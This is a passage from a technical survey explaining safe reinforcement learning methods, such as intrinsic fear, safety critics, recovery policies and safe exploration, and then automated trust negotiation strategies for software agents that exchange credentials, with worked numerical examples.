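Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with a complete policy, checks where it could lead to a fail state, changes the policy there and repeats. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the existing test problems and solved almost all of them within a second. On a new problem based on the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must keep flying between obstacles, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's.

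The algorithm can check a policy that a neural network has learned. If the policy leads to a crash, the algorithm can search back along the path for the action that took the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. That action is the one to correct, and it may come long before the crash.

This notion of safety ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one. Both of the rover's routes carry some risk, so if it has no other choice, its starting point already counts as unsafe. The test suits dangers that a careful agent can rule out, such as driving into a wall, but the rover still needs a risk limit for loose sand.

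## Learning which states are dangerous

These planners start from a model that specifies which states are fatal and where each action can lead. A rover on unexplored terrain has no such model, so it must learn which states are dangerous.

Agents are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which they act, receive rewards and adjust their policies to earn more. But a rover that learns only by trial and error must fall into a crater to learn that the fall is fatal. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to be Safe* that learning and safety therefore seem at odds. One solution is to let the agent have accidents where they do little harm, such as in a simulator, and apply what it learns elsewhere. Another is to give it enough knowledge at the start to avoid accidents.

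### Learning from accidents

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that some simulated agents have to keep relearning to avoid a danger, such as falling off a cliff, even after experiencing it many times.

Their agents use a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the training program moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus the highest estimate for the next state s′. As the agent improves, its recent experience soon contains almost no accidents. The network keeps adjusting to that experience, so its estimates for the cliff edge drift, and eventually the agent walks off again. A large penalty for falling doesn't prevent this, because it affects the network only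 while there are falls in the training data.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player on a hill earns more per turn the higher it stands, but falls to its death if it goes past the top. The player should climb when it is below a certain height and back away when it is above it. A standard network soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to climb wherever it stood.

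Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last k states on a "danger" list and the earlier states of that run on a "safe" list. It trains F on equal numbers from both lists, so old disasters stay in the training data. The target for Q becomes

r + max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

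where λ sets the strength of the fear. With k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent in the hill game stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply showing the original network its past catastrophes more often, but that didn't help.

The warning has to come early enough. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, some agents with a small k kept failing because F warned them only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore increased k to 20. Even with an early warning, a large enough reward for taking risks can outweigh the fear penalty. This may be why agents with intrinsic fear scored more points in the video game Seaquest but died about as often as before.

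Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate F reduces the average reward per step by at most λε, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is the probability that the best policy visits a danger state. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40 and ε = 2.5%, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible reward. The result is therefore of little use when the best policy often visits danger states.

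### Scoring actions by their danger

A safety critic is a network that estimates, separately from reward, how likely an action is to end in an accident. The agent may not take any action that scores above a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate this score with Geibel's recursion for risk, but discount future risk by a factor γ at every step.

Suppose a robot is walking straight towards a cliff and γ is 0.8. Another step forward scores 0.51 when the robot is three steps from the edge, 0.64 at two steps and 0.8 at one. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot therefore stops two steps from the edge.

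These scores assume that the robot will keep walking. If it would turn round one step from the edge, moving to that point from two steps away is harmless and should score 0. A critic that learns from the clumsy policies of early training will therefore score actions as dangerous even when a more careful agent could take them safely. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already restricts. In the example, this critic would block only the last step.

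In training, the agent first practises an easier task in a setting where accidents are acceptable, and then learns a harder task under the critic's restrictions. If every action it considers scores above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts, a third as often as a robot without a critic. On a course with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of attempts while learning. It crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 and went the long way round when it was 0.05.

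Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of failure stays within the threshold under certain assumptions, which they don't claim hold in their experiments. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover everything the agent later meets, and every safe state must offer a safe action. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to an accident does so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out small risks that add up. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step. With γ = 0.8, its score is

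0.8 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.038

which is below a threshold of 0.05, yet over 100 steps the robot will fall 63% of the time.

A critic can also underestimate danger, because a neural network has to guess the scores of actions that its data doesn't include. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make it err on the side of caution. Their training program minimises

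α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the policy would choose now) + ½ × average squared error

where the error is the distance from the usual target. The first part raises the danger scores of actions that the agent favours but hasn't tried, and α determines by how much.

This critic needs only a signal that an accident has happened. In simulated tasks, including pushing blocks with a robot arm and walking on four legs, it reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures remained even with the permitted risk set to zero, because the critic had little training at the start. The average number of failures per run fell below the limit after about 500 runs.

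The method comes with an upper bound on the probability of failure after each change of policy:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted risk, ζ the sampling error, Δ the critic's overestimate, and δ a limit on how much the policy can change at once. ε_C is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the risk in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C. The critic's overestimate would have to be about 14 times ε_C to cancel it, so the bound may well exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The measured failures are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

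### Asking whether any escape remains

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner driver who runs off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous to practise on. If an instructor could take the wheel in time, the learner could keep practising there. The road's danger depends on whether anyone could still steer out of trouble, not on how well the learner drives.

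They therefore train two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy tries only to avoid accidents. A critic estimates how dangerous an action would be if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards. If the score is below a threshold, the agent takes the task policy's action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The critic's target is

c + (1 − c) γ V(s′)

where c is 1 if the step causes an accident and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) estimates the danger that remains in the next state under the recovery policy.

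Suppose nothing happens by chance, and every dead end leads to an accident within H steps. Under the best recovery policy, a state with an escape has a danger of exactly 0, and a dead end has a danger of at least γ^(H−1), which is 0.41 when γ = 0.8 and H = 5. An action leading to a dead end then scores at least 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.33, so a threshold at that value blocks it and allows every action that leaves an escape. When outcomes depend on chance, safe states also have some danger, and the gap between them and dead ends narrows or disappears. Zhang and colleagues lower the threshold in practice to allow for this.

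The method was tested in five simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot had to reach a target without entering forbidden areas. An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has a recovery policy, but its critic estimates how dangerous the task policy is.

| Task | Accidents in training, no safeguards | Recovery RL | Dead-end method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,642 | 311 | 119 |
| Dynamic | 3,330 | 92 | 86 |
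| Point robot | 12,375 | 408 | 236 |
| Car | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 31,450 | 546 | 706 |

The dead-end method also interfered less. On the point robot's task, its average reward was 14.1, compared with 1.2 for Recovery RL and 12.6 with no safeguards. But the table leaves out accidents that occurred before training began, when the simulated robot crashed many times to produce data for the critic and the recovery policy. Both had learned from two million recorded steps, half from an agent without safeguards and half from random actions. Zhang and colleagues wanted these records to contain many kinds of accident.

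### Exploring without accidents

A rover on Mars can't be replaced if it crashes, so it needs a rule for exploring that keeps it safe from the first step. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposes one. Lipton and colleagues report that it defines a state as fatal if the agent cannot return from it to its start. The designer doesn't have to list craters and sand traps, because a rover that can always drive back isn't stuck in either. The definition also forbids some harmless moves, such as rolling down a bank that it can't climb back up on the way to a second lander. To apply the definition, the rover has to know before it sets out whether it can get back.

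It can work this out if danger changes gradually from place to place. Suppose a sensor measures how unstable the ground is, and the rover gets stuck where the reading exceeds 1.0. The reading here is 0.3, and it changes by at most 0.2 per metre. The ground is then safe for at least

(1.0 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.5 metres

in every direction. If the rover drives 3 metres and reads 0.5, it can be sure of another 2.5 metres. Its safe area now extends 5.5 metres from the starting point in that direction. If it reads 0.9 instead, it can be sure of only half a metre more, which takes it no further than before. Mathematicians call such a limit on the rate of change Lipschitz continuity.

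This calculation assumes that the reading rises by at most 0.2 per metre. If it can rise by 0.4, the ground may become fatal after 1.75 metres, half the distance that the rover treats as safe. The designer has to get this limit from a source other than the rover's own exploration.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, argue that every method needs an assumption of this kind. Once an agent has used all its knowledge to make its safe area as large as possible, it can extend the area only if measurements inside it provide information about the states outside. Without some form of continuity they provide none, and the agent can't tell whether its first step across the boundary is safe.

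### Four methods from 2026

Yang and colleagues start with a set of possible results for every action, wide enough to include the true one. Their program finds the largest area in which the agent can stay safe whichever results occur. The agent gathers data there, the program uses the data and continuity to rule out some of the possible results, and the area grows. The process stops when more data would no longer enlarge the area and a larger area would no longer improve the data. Yang and colleagues assume that results don't depend on chance and that somebody can start each run with the agent in any state.

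A rover's wheels can skid, so it may not end up where it was sent. *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, by Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), allows for this. Before the robot heads for a place, the program checks that the place is safe and that the robot can get back from it. It also checks both conditions for every other place where the robot might end up by accident. The program predicts danger with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each unvisited place an estimated danger μ and an uncertainty σ, which is larger further from past measurements. A place counts as safe if μ + βσ is below the limit, so a higher β makes the robot more cautious. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and a limit of 1.0, the place counts as safe if β is 2 but not if β is 3.

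Shinde and colleagues tested this on simulated terrain with eight arrangements of hazards. In 80 runs on a grid, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. It reached the goal every time without exceeding the danger limit, whereas a robot using an earlier method that ignores skidding exceeded the limit in 65% of runs.

On open ground, where the program uses approximations, the robot exceeded the limit in 6.8% of 425 runs and reached the goal in 70%. A less cautious version, which lowers β whenever the robot runs out of places to go, reached the goal in 88% of runs and exceeded the limit in 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings, which determine the assumed rate at which danger changes. The rover with the wrong figure per metre had the same problem.

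*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy that is already safe, for example one trained in a simulator, and sets a limit d on the total harm from its mishaps. Before each action, the program adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. With a limit of 1.0 and harm so far of 0.4, the agent may take an action with an estimated harm of 0.5, but not one with 0.7.

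The agent practises bolder behaviour inside a model that it learns from its real runs. Each practice run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. This encourages the agent to find ways to collect more reward without using up the budget. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the method collected roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

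The pessimistic estimate can make the agent too cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw several models consistent with what the agent knows, and accept a policy only if its expected cost in every model is no more than the budget minus a margin. In two simulated tasks, this method kept the cost within the budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both.

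Their proof requires enough samples that at least one is probably close to the truth. The number M must satisfy

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ)))

where δ is the permitted chance of missing the truth, n the number of quantities that describe the state, and B a limit on the error of the initial model. φ increases as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05, n = 4, B = 2 and φ = 3, the program would need about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice. For the race car, they replaced the Gaussian process of the proof with a group of neural networks.

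| Method | What it needs in advance | What it promises | Violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A set of results for each action that includes the true one; continuity; no chance | No violation | None on classic control tasks |
| Shinde and colleagues | The odds of skidding; a limit on how fast danger changes; a safe area to start in | A low probability of violation | None in 80 grid runs; 6.8% of 425 runs on open ground |
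| Wendl and colleagues | A safe cautious policy; continuity | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | None in five simulated tasks or on the car |
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model with a known maximum error; at least one safe policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | None in two simulated tasks or on the car |

The zeros in the last column don't all mean the same thing. Shinde and colleagues count every run in which the robot exceeds the limit even once. Wendl and colleagues usually average the cost over 128 runs, which can hide a few bad runs among many good ones. Vignola and colleagues define the cost in their car test as the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so a budget can allow a gentle bump. Allowing one is reasonable for a toy car, but an average cost is a poor measure of safety when a single accident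 ends the mission.

The race car results come from two overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, with five repetitions in one case and three in the other. Both methods assume that someone returns the agent to a starting position after each run. A rover would have to drive back by itself, and both teams call learning without such resets an open problem.

### Learning danger from people

All four methods rely on prior knowledge, some of which can come from people. Wendl and colleagues mention demonstrations as one source of a cautious policy. But a demonstration of a safe trip contains no accidents, so the agent has to infer the danger from what the person avoids.

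Suppose an experienced driver takes a rover between two camps 20 times. The straight route takes 10 minutes, but she always makes a detour that takes 14. A common model of human choice makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(−cost). If the driver cared only about minutes, she would choose the detour with probability

e^(−14) / (e^(−10) + e^(−14)) ≈ 1.8%

and would almost never do so 20 times in a row. She must be avoiding something on the straight route. It could be a sand trap, but it could also be a rule against disturbing the ground there, and the trips don't reveal which part of the route she objects to. An agent that rules out the whole route gives up some convenience. An agent that guesses the wrong ten metres may drive into the trap.

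Demonstrations also show only what is safe for the demonstrator. A ledge she crosses every day may be dangerous for a rover that steers less accurately, so the agent still has to check whether its own policy could follow her route safely.

People can instead compare two trips and choose the one they prefer. Under the same model of choice, if a person prefers trip A to trip B 80% of the time, B's cost is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units. People can compare simulated crashes, so nobody has to demonstrate a real one. But they can judge only the dangers they recognise. If loose sand under a hard crust looks like firm ground to them, their choices will not reflect the difference.

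Some methods require more input from people. In SAVED, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe it, the user provides both demonstrations and a function that reports whether any given state is safe. By writing that function, the user does much of the work that the agent was supposed to do.

### Dangers that other agents create

Unlike sand, which stays roughly where it is, other agents move. Suppose the rover's reading of 0.3 comes from a drilling machine that shakes the ground and can move half a metre per minute. The safe distance of 3.5 metres then shrinks by half a metre every minute, so after seven minutes the reading no longer guarantees any safe distance. The rover has to keep taking new readings, and it can no longer assume that the way back will stay open.

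Shinde and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with a robot arm that had to push past containers without tipping them over. Their program measures danger relative to each container, so earlier measurements remain useful after the container moves. In 55 simulated runs, the arm tipped a container too far in at most 3.6% of cases, compared with 51% for a method that ignored uncertainty about the movements. But with several containers, the safe area can shrink as they shift, and the arm is no longer guaranteed a way back. These containers move only when the arm pushes them, and containers that moved by themselves toward their own destinations would be harder to allow for.

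Another agent can also change its policy without any visible sign. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that entering a crossing is safe because the other robot gives way 99 times in 100. The other robot's owner then updates its software, and it gives way only half the time. The first robot's critic still gives the crossing a low danger score. Zhang and colleagues keep the critic and the recovery policy fixed while the agent learns its task because this makes training more stable. Keeping them fixed would be unwise in a warehouse where the other robots are learning too. But if both robots keep learning, each one's estimates may be based on a policy the other no longer follows.

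These changes are safety threats, since nobody intends the harm. An opponent, by contrast, can choose to attack where the agent's estimate is most wrong. Suppose a courier robot has used an alley 1,000 times without a robbery. If robberies happen by chance at a fixed rate, the robot can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3% per trip. That bound doesn't apply to a thief who has watched the robot settle on the alley and can choose when to rob it. He may have left it alone so that it would carry something valuable that way.

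Opponents can also remove the gradual change that safe exploration depends on. Shinde and colleagues list landmines among the hazards their simulated terrain could represent, and they assume a sensor whose reading rises as the robot approaches a hazard. Someone laying mines to stop the robot would look for a type the sensor doesn't detect. The reading would then stay at 0.3 until the mine exploded, and the calculation of 3.5 safe metres would be worthless.

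An opponent can exploit an agent's caution. With intrinsic fear, the agent keeps treating the states that led to old disasters as dangerous, so a thief who ambushes the courier a few times on its best road may keep it off that road long after he has left. Under Wendl and colleagues' rule, the cost so far counts against the budget, so an opponent who causes a few minor collisions early in a run can force the agent back to its cautious policy for the rest of it. If he knows that policy, he can also predict where the agent will go next. As with attacks that imitate faults, the opponent benefits from a response that would be sensible if the harm had happened by chance.

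When other agents are present, guarantees that cover every possible result are more reliable than those based on frequencies. Yang and colleagues' motivating example is a car that might hit other vehicles as it explores, but their proof assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the car's own action. Drivers who choose freely violate that assumption. The idea of a safe area still applies to them if the set of possible results includes every move another driver could make, much as the underwater vehicle's planner allowed for every movement of the ships.

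The agent can't conclude from a thousand peaceful encounters that a driver is unable to swerve, even though a thousand readings can rule out a sudden drop in ordinary ground. It can use data to estimate the other vehicle's top speed, but it has to allow for any movement within that speed. A hostile vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 20 metres after ten seconds, so an agent that allows for every position the vehicle could reach has much less room to move than one that relies on the driver's habits.

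## How two strangers exchange credentials

Neither a buying agent nor a supplier can take back a credential once the other has read it, so each has to decide before every message what to show. If each waits for the other to go first, the supplier never sells the paint manufacturer any solvent.

A supplier and a manufacturer that have never met can't rely on accounts or names. Winsborough and colleagues point out that capabilities don't help them either. A capability is a digital token that grants a specific right, such as downloading one price list, and the supplier would have to give it to the manufacturer beforehand.

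In SSL, the protocol that web browsers once used for secure connections, the server shows its certificate before it learns anything about the visitor, so it can't hold back a sensitive one. A visitor who finds the certificate insufficient can't ask for another. These limits matter little when a certificate only names a website, but they don't suit a supplier whose certificates are sensitive.

Their alternative is trust negotiation, in which two programs exchange credentials step by step. The credentials one side shows give the other a reason to show more. Some later work uses the term more broadly. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for software agents, it also covers delegation and access control.

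### A rule for each credential

A disclosure rule is the condition the other party must meet before an agent shows a credential. The simplest policy is to use one rule for every credential, but this can deadlock the exchange. Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent shows nothing until it has seen the supplier's quality certificate, and the supplier shows that certificate only to registered businesses. When the supplier asks for the manufacturer's trade registration, the buying agent refuses to show it first, even though anyone can look it up, and neither side can proceed.

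Winsborough and colleagues therefore give each credential its own rule. This lets the buying agent show its registration to anyone while protecting its credit rating. A rule can combine several credentials with "and" and "or". Yu, Winslett and Seamons (2001), in *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, describe a landscape designer who orders plants from a nursery and wants an exemption from sales tax. The nursery asks for a reseller's licence and either a credit card or an account with the nursery. The designer will show her licence to anyone, but she will show her credit card only to members of a business association.

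A rule must not depend on the absence of a credential. If the supplier refused any buyer with a credential that recorded a safety violation, a buyer with such a credential would not show it. Under this restriction, extra credentials can satisfy a rule but never break it. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and the main proofs about trust negotiation depend on it.

The other party must also trust whoever issued the credential. Suppose the buyer has never heard of the inspection firm that issued the supplier's quality certificate. The supplier can attach a second credential, in which a standards body the buyer knows vouches for the firm. Such chains can be any length, but each link adds another party whose judgement the buyer has to rely on. Winsborough and colleagues' rule language lets an agent count the links and refuse chains that are too long. The examples below treat a credential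 and its chain as one item.

### Showing everything that is unlocked

Suppose the two companies' agents have these rules, and the supplier will quote a price once it has seen the buyer's credit rating.

| Holder | Credential | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Trade registration | Anyone |
| Buyer | Tax certificate | Anyone |
| Buyer | Credit rating | A party that has shown a quality certificate |
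| Supplier | Trade membership | Anyone |
| Supplier | Quality certificate | A party that has shown a trade registration |

Winsborough and colleagues model a negotiation as a sequence of credential sets C₀, C₁, …, C_m. The buyer discloses the even-numbered sets and the supplier the odd-numbered ones. A set unlocks a credential if it satisfies that credential's rule. C₀ may contain only open credentials, which anyone may see, and C_i must unlock everything in C_(i+1). The negotiation succeeds if one of the buyer's sets satisfies the supplier's condition for a quote.

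Under the eager strategy, each side sends every credential that the other has unlocked. Leaving out repeats, the negotiation runs as follows:

1. The buyer sends its registration and tax certificate.
2. The supplier sends its trade membership and, because it has seen the registration, its quality certificate.
3. The buyer sends its credit rating.

The supplier now has what it needs to quote a price. The two agents have shown each other five credentials in three messages, although the supplier didn't need the buyer's tax certificate and the buyer didn't need the supplier's trade membership.

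If the supplier's message contains nothing new, or unlocks nothing new, the buyer gives up. This limits how long an eager negotiation can last. In the formal model, each side resends its earlier credentials, so its sets keep growing until it has nothing to add. A buyer with three credentials can send at most four sets of increasing size, counting the empty set, and a supplier with two can send at most three. Because the sides take turns, the one with fewer credentials determines the maximum number of messages:

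2 × min(buyer's credentials + 1, supplier's credentials + 1) = 2 × min(4, 3) = 6

The eager strategy is also complete, meaning that it succeeds whenever the rules allow any negotiation to succeed. We can show this by comparing any successful negotiation with the eager one, message by message. The eager buyer starts by sending all its open credentials, so its first message includes every credential in the other negotiation's first message. If an eager message includes every credential in its counterpart, then by monotonicity it unlocks at least as much. The eager agent that receives it sends everything it unlocks, so the next eager message also includes every credential in its counterpart. When the other negotiation reaches the message that satisfies the supplier, the eager one has sent at least the same credentials, so it has succeeded too. This also shows that no other strategy can succeed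 in fewer messages.

Winsborough and colleagues built a prototype that used the eager strategy. A successful negotiation took 8 to 14 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, most of it spent checking what the credentials proved. The prototype did not yet make agents prove that the credentials they sent were their own.

### Asking before showing

Under the parsimonious strategy, the agents exchange only requests until they know that the negotiation will succeed. After the buyer has asked for a quote, the same two companies would proceed like this:

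1. The supplier asks for the credit rating.
2. The buyer asks for the quality certificate.
3. The supplier asks for the registration.
4. The buyer sends its registration and repeats its request for the quality certificate.
5. The supplier sends its quality certificate.
6. The buyer sends its credit rating.

Winsborough and colleagues call the third message the point of confidence, because it is a request for something the buyer can show to anyone. The agents then work back through the earlier requests. They show three credentials and keep the tax certificate and trade membership private.

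The strategy works because an agent that can't yet answer a request replies with a counter-request describing exactly the sets of credentials that would unlock an answer. Any set that satisfies the counter-request therefore makes it possible to satisfy the request before it, and so on back to the original. Winsborough and colleagues prove that the parsimonious strategy is also complete. If success is possible, the agents reach the point of confidence within the same maximum number of messages as in an eager negotiation. If they reach it at message k, counting the buyer's enquiry as message 0, the whole negotiation takes 2k + 1 messages. Here k is 3, so it takes seven.

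The parsimonious strategy's extra messages are worthwhile only if the agents hold credentials that are irrelevant to the deal. In Winsborough and colleagues' example, a manufacturer books a shipment from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Both strategies lead the two sides to show all seven of their credentials, but the parsimonious one takes eight stages instead of six.

Nor does the parsimonious strategy always find the smallest exchange. Each message contains no more than it needs to unlock the next step, but the total may still include something unnecessary. Suppose the supplier will accept either of two pairs of documents:

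- the registration and a bank reference, which the buyer shows only for a trade membership
- the tax certificate and an insurance certificate, which the buyer shows only for a quality certificate

The supplier will show its membership or its quality certificate in return for the buyer's registration or tax certificate. The buyer opens with its registration, and the supplier happens to reply with its quality certificate. That unlocks the insurance certificate, so the buyer also has to send its tax certificate, and it has shown three documents when two would have been enough. Opening with the tax certificate wouldn't have been safe either, because the supplier could have replied with its membership.

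Working out a counter-request can also take a lot of computation. The obvious method lists every set of credentials that would answer the request and combines their rules with "or", but an agent with 20 credentials has more than a million possible sets. *PRUNES* (Yu, Ma and Winslett, 2000) offers a strategy that is also complete and shows no irrelevant credentials. With n credentials, the number of messages grows at most in proportion to n², and the computing time is at most proportional to n times the total size of the rules.

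### When each waits for the other

With one rule changed, the supplier shows its quality certificate only to a party that has shown a credit rating. The buyer still requires the certificate before it shows its rating.

With the eager strategy, the buyer sends its registration and tax certificate, and the supplier sends its trade membership. That unlocks nothing, so the buyer gives up without a quote, even though the agents have shown three credentials between them.

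With the parsimonious strategy, the supplier asks for the credit rating, the buyer asks for the quality certificate, and the supplier asks for the credit rating again. A program that detects the repetition can stop there. Otherwise it can stop after eight requests, because Winsborough and colleagues show that a negotiation that can succeed reaches the point of confidence within 2 × (number of buyer's credentials + 1) requests. Neither side has shown a credential, but each has learned what the other would want to see.

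Both strategies are complete and the rules allow no successful exchange, so a better strategy wouldn't help. Each company has the credentials the other wants to see, and both want the deal. Each rule is a reasonable security measure against an opponent, but together they stop the buying agent from reaching its goal without anyone intending it, which is a safety threat under the workshop definition.

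A cycle doesn't block the exchange if there is another route. For example, if the supplier would show its quality certificate in return for either a credit rating or a registration, both strategies would succeed through the registration. If there is no other route, somebody has to relax a rule or bring in a third party, such as a lawyer who collects both documents before handing them over. Li, Li and Winsborough use cryptography for such cases in *Automated Trust Negotiation Using Cryptographic Credentials*.

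Another way to prevent cycles is to make one side identify itself openly. The digital identity wallets that every EU member state must provide by December 2026 work this way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (European Commission, 2024) lets the issuer of a credential attach a disclosure rule to it. When a business or public office asks for the credential, the wallet must check whether the requester meets the rule and tell the user the result. *Wallet Embedded Disclosure Policies* (More, 2025) describes rules that list permitted organisations and rules that list the authorities from which an organisation's certificate must derive.

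The organisation always presents its certificate first, so neither side waits for the other. This is reasonable for a tax office, which has no reason to hide what it is, but it wouldn't suit a supplier whose certificate names its largest customer. The rules are also cruder than those in trust negotiation. According to More, they may not be able to express conditions such as time or place, and an issuer generally has to reissue the credential to change a rule.

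### Strategies that work together

So far both companies have used the same strategy. But each chooses its own software, and Yu, Winslett and Seamons found that no two of the strategies proposed up to 2001 worked together. Suppose an eager buyer meets a parsimonious supplier. The buyer sends its open credentials and expects some in return, but the supplier replies with a request. The buyer receives no new credentials and gives up, although the rules would have allowed a deal.

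Yu and colleagues first defined a common protocol called TrustBuilder. A message can contain credentials, disclosure rules, or access to whatever the client originally asked for. No agent may send the same credential or rule twice, or show a credential before the other side has met the rule for disclosing it. An empty message ends the negotiation.

They then worked out how much an agent must reveal to keep a negotiation going, mainly by using a disclosure tree. The root of the tree is the service the client wants, and the credentials that would unlock each item sit below it. In the original buying case, the tree is a single line from the quote to the credit rating, then the quality certificate, then the registration. A rule that required two credentials together would make the tree branch, and a rule that offered a choice would produce a separate tree for each option. The negotiation can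 succeed exactly when at least one tree ends only in open credentials.

An agent sees only part of these trees at first, because it doesn't know the other side's rules. Yu and colleagues require each message to leave the other side with at least one tree it can extend, unless the sender can tell that no tree will succeed. They prove that any two strategies that meet this requirement succeed together whenever success is possible. An agent can even switch from one such strategy to another halfway through. The family of these strategies is also closed, meaning that any strategy that works with every member is also a member.

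Two of its members are simple enough for practical use. TrustBuilder-Simple sends all unlocked credentials, and the rules for the locked ones. TrustBuilder-Relevant does the same but leaves out anything that has no connection with the service the client wants. Suppose the supplier uses the first and the buyer the second, with the original rules:

1. The supplier sends its trade membership, its condition for a quote and its rule for the quality certificate.
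2. The buyer sends its registration and its rule for the credit rating.
3. The supplier sends its quality certificate.
4. The buyer sends its credit rating.

The supplier chose a strategy that led it to show its trade membership unnecessarily, but the buyer kept its tax certificate private. Each company can therefore decide how cautious to be without putting the deal at risk.

This result assumes that agents may show their disclosure rules to anyone. *Limiting the Disclosure of Access Control Policies during Automated Trust Negotiation* (Seamons, Winslett and Yu, 2001) shows that the rules themselves can be sensitive. For example, if a supplier shows a delivery schedule only to employees of a particular aircraft maker, anyone who reads that rule can guess who the customer is.

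### Comparing the costs

Counting credentials treats a trade registration and a credit rating as equally private. In *Optimizing Cost-sensitive Trust-negotiation Protocols*, Chen, Clarke and colleagues (2004) assign each credential a cost that reflects its sensitivity and look for the successful exchange with the lowest total cost. If every rule can be met with a single credential, a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm solves the problem quickly. If rules can demand several credentials together, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

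The same algorithm still gives good approximate answers. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 negotiations in which each side had seven credentials, and 8,600 of them could succeed. The algorithm found the lowest-cost exchange in 8,133 of those. The eager strategy cost more than twice as much on average. In the 1,400 negotiations that could not succeed, the algorithm disclosed no credentials, while the eager strategy disclosed some before it stopped.

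To use this method, the agents must first tell each other all their rules and costs, and an agent could lie. If the buyer exaggerates the sensitivity of its own credentials, the method will favour exchanges in which the supplier shows more. Chen and colleagues also consider selfish agents, each minimising its own cost, and note that there may be no exchange that does this for both.

The parsimonious strategy requires less openness than this, but its requests still reveal information. An agent that answers a request for its credit rating with a counter-request suggests that it has a credit rating. The eager strategy reveals nothing about a credential until the other side has met the rule for that credential, and *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006) describes it as one of the few strategies that don't let an opponent make such inferences.

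An eager agent is easy to exploit. A fraudster who poses as a supplier can connect, ask for nothing and collect every open credential the buyer has. If he has a genuine quality certificate, he gets the credit rating too. A parsimonious buyer sees what the other side wants before it shows anything, so its principal can object to an unusual demand. But with either strategy, the buyer can't tell whether a supplier needs the credit rating or only wants to know how high a price the buyer can afford, and disclosure rules don't control what the supplier does with the rating after seeing it.

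A parsimonious agent also depends on the other side to keep its word. The buyer sends its registration because the supplier has implied that it will send its quality certificate in return. Winsborough and colleagues call this bargaining "in good faith", and without it they can't guarantee that each disclosure is as small as possible. However, the rules limit the damage if the supplier takes the registration and disappears, because the buyer has revealed only something it would have shown to anyone.

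Winsborough and colleagues suggest combining the eager and parsimonious strategies. The manufacturer would mark each credential as suitable for one or the other. The agents would first try to reach a deal by freely exchanging the less sensitive credentials, and would turn to requests only if that failed. The first phase could also help an agent judge whether its partner bargains in good faith before disclosing anything more sensitive.

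Baselice, Bonatti and Faella (2007), in *On Interoperable Trust Negotiation Strategies*, object that earlier results depend on assumptions that cannot always be guaranteed. They assume instead that each side wants the transaction to succeed. This is reasonable for a supplier selling solvent, even one that would like to know the buyer's price limit, but not for a fraudster who only wants to collect credentials.

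## What a negotiator reveals without showing a credential

A stranger can sometimes learn something about an agent's principal by asking for a credential and watching how the agent replies, even if the agent never shows it.

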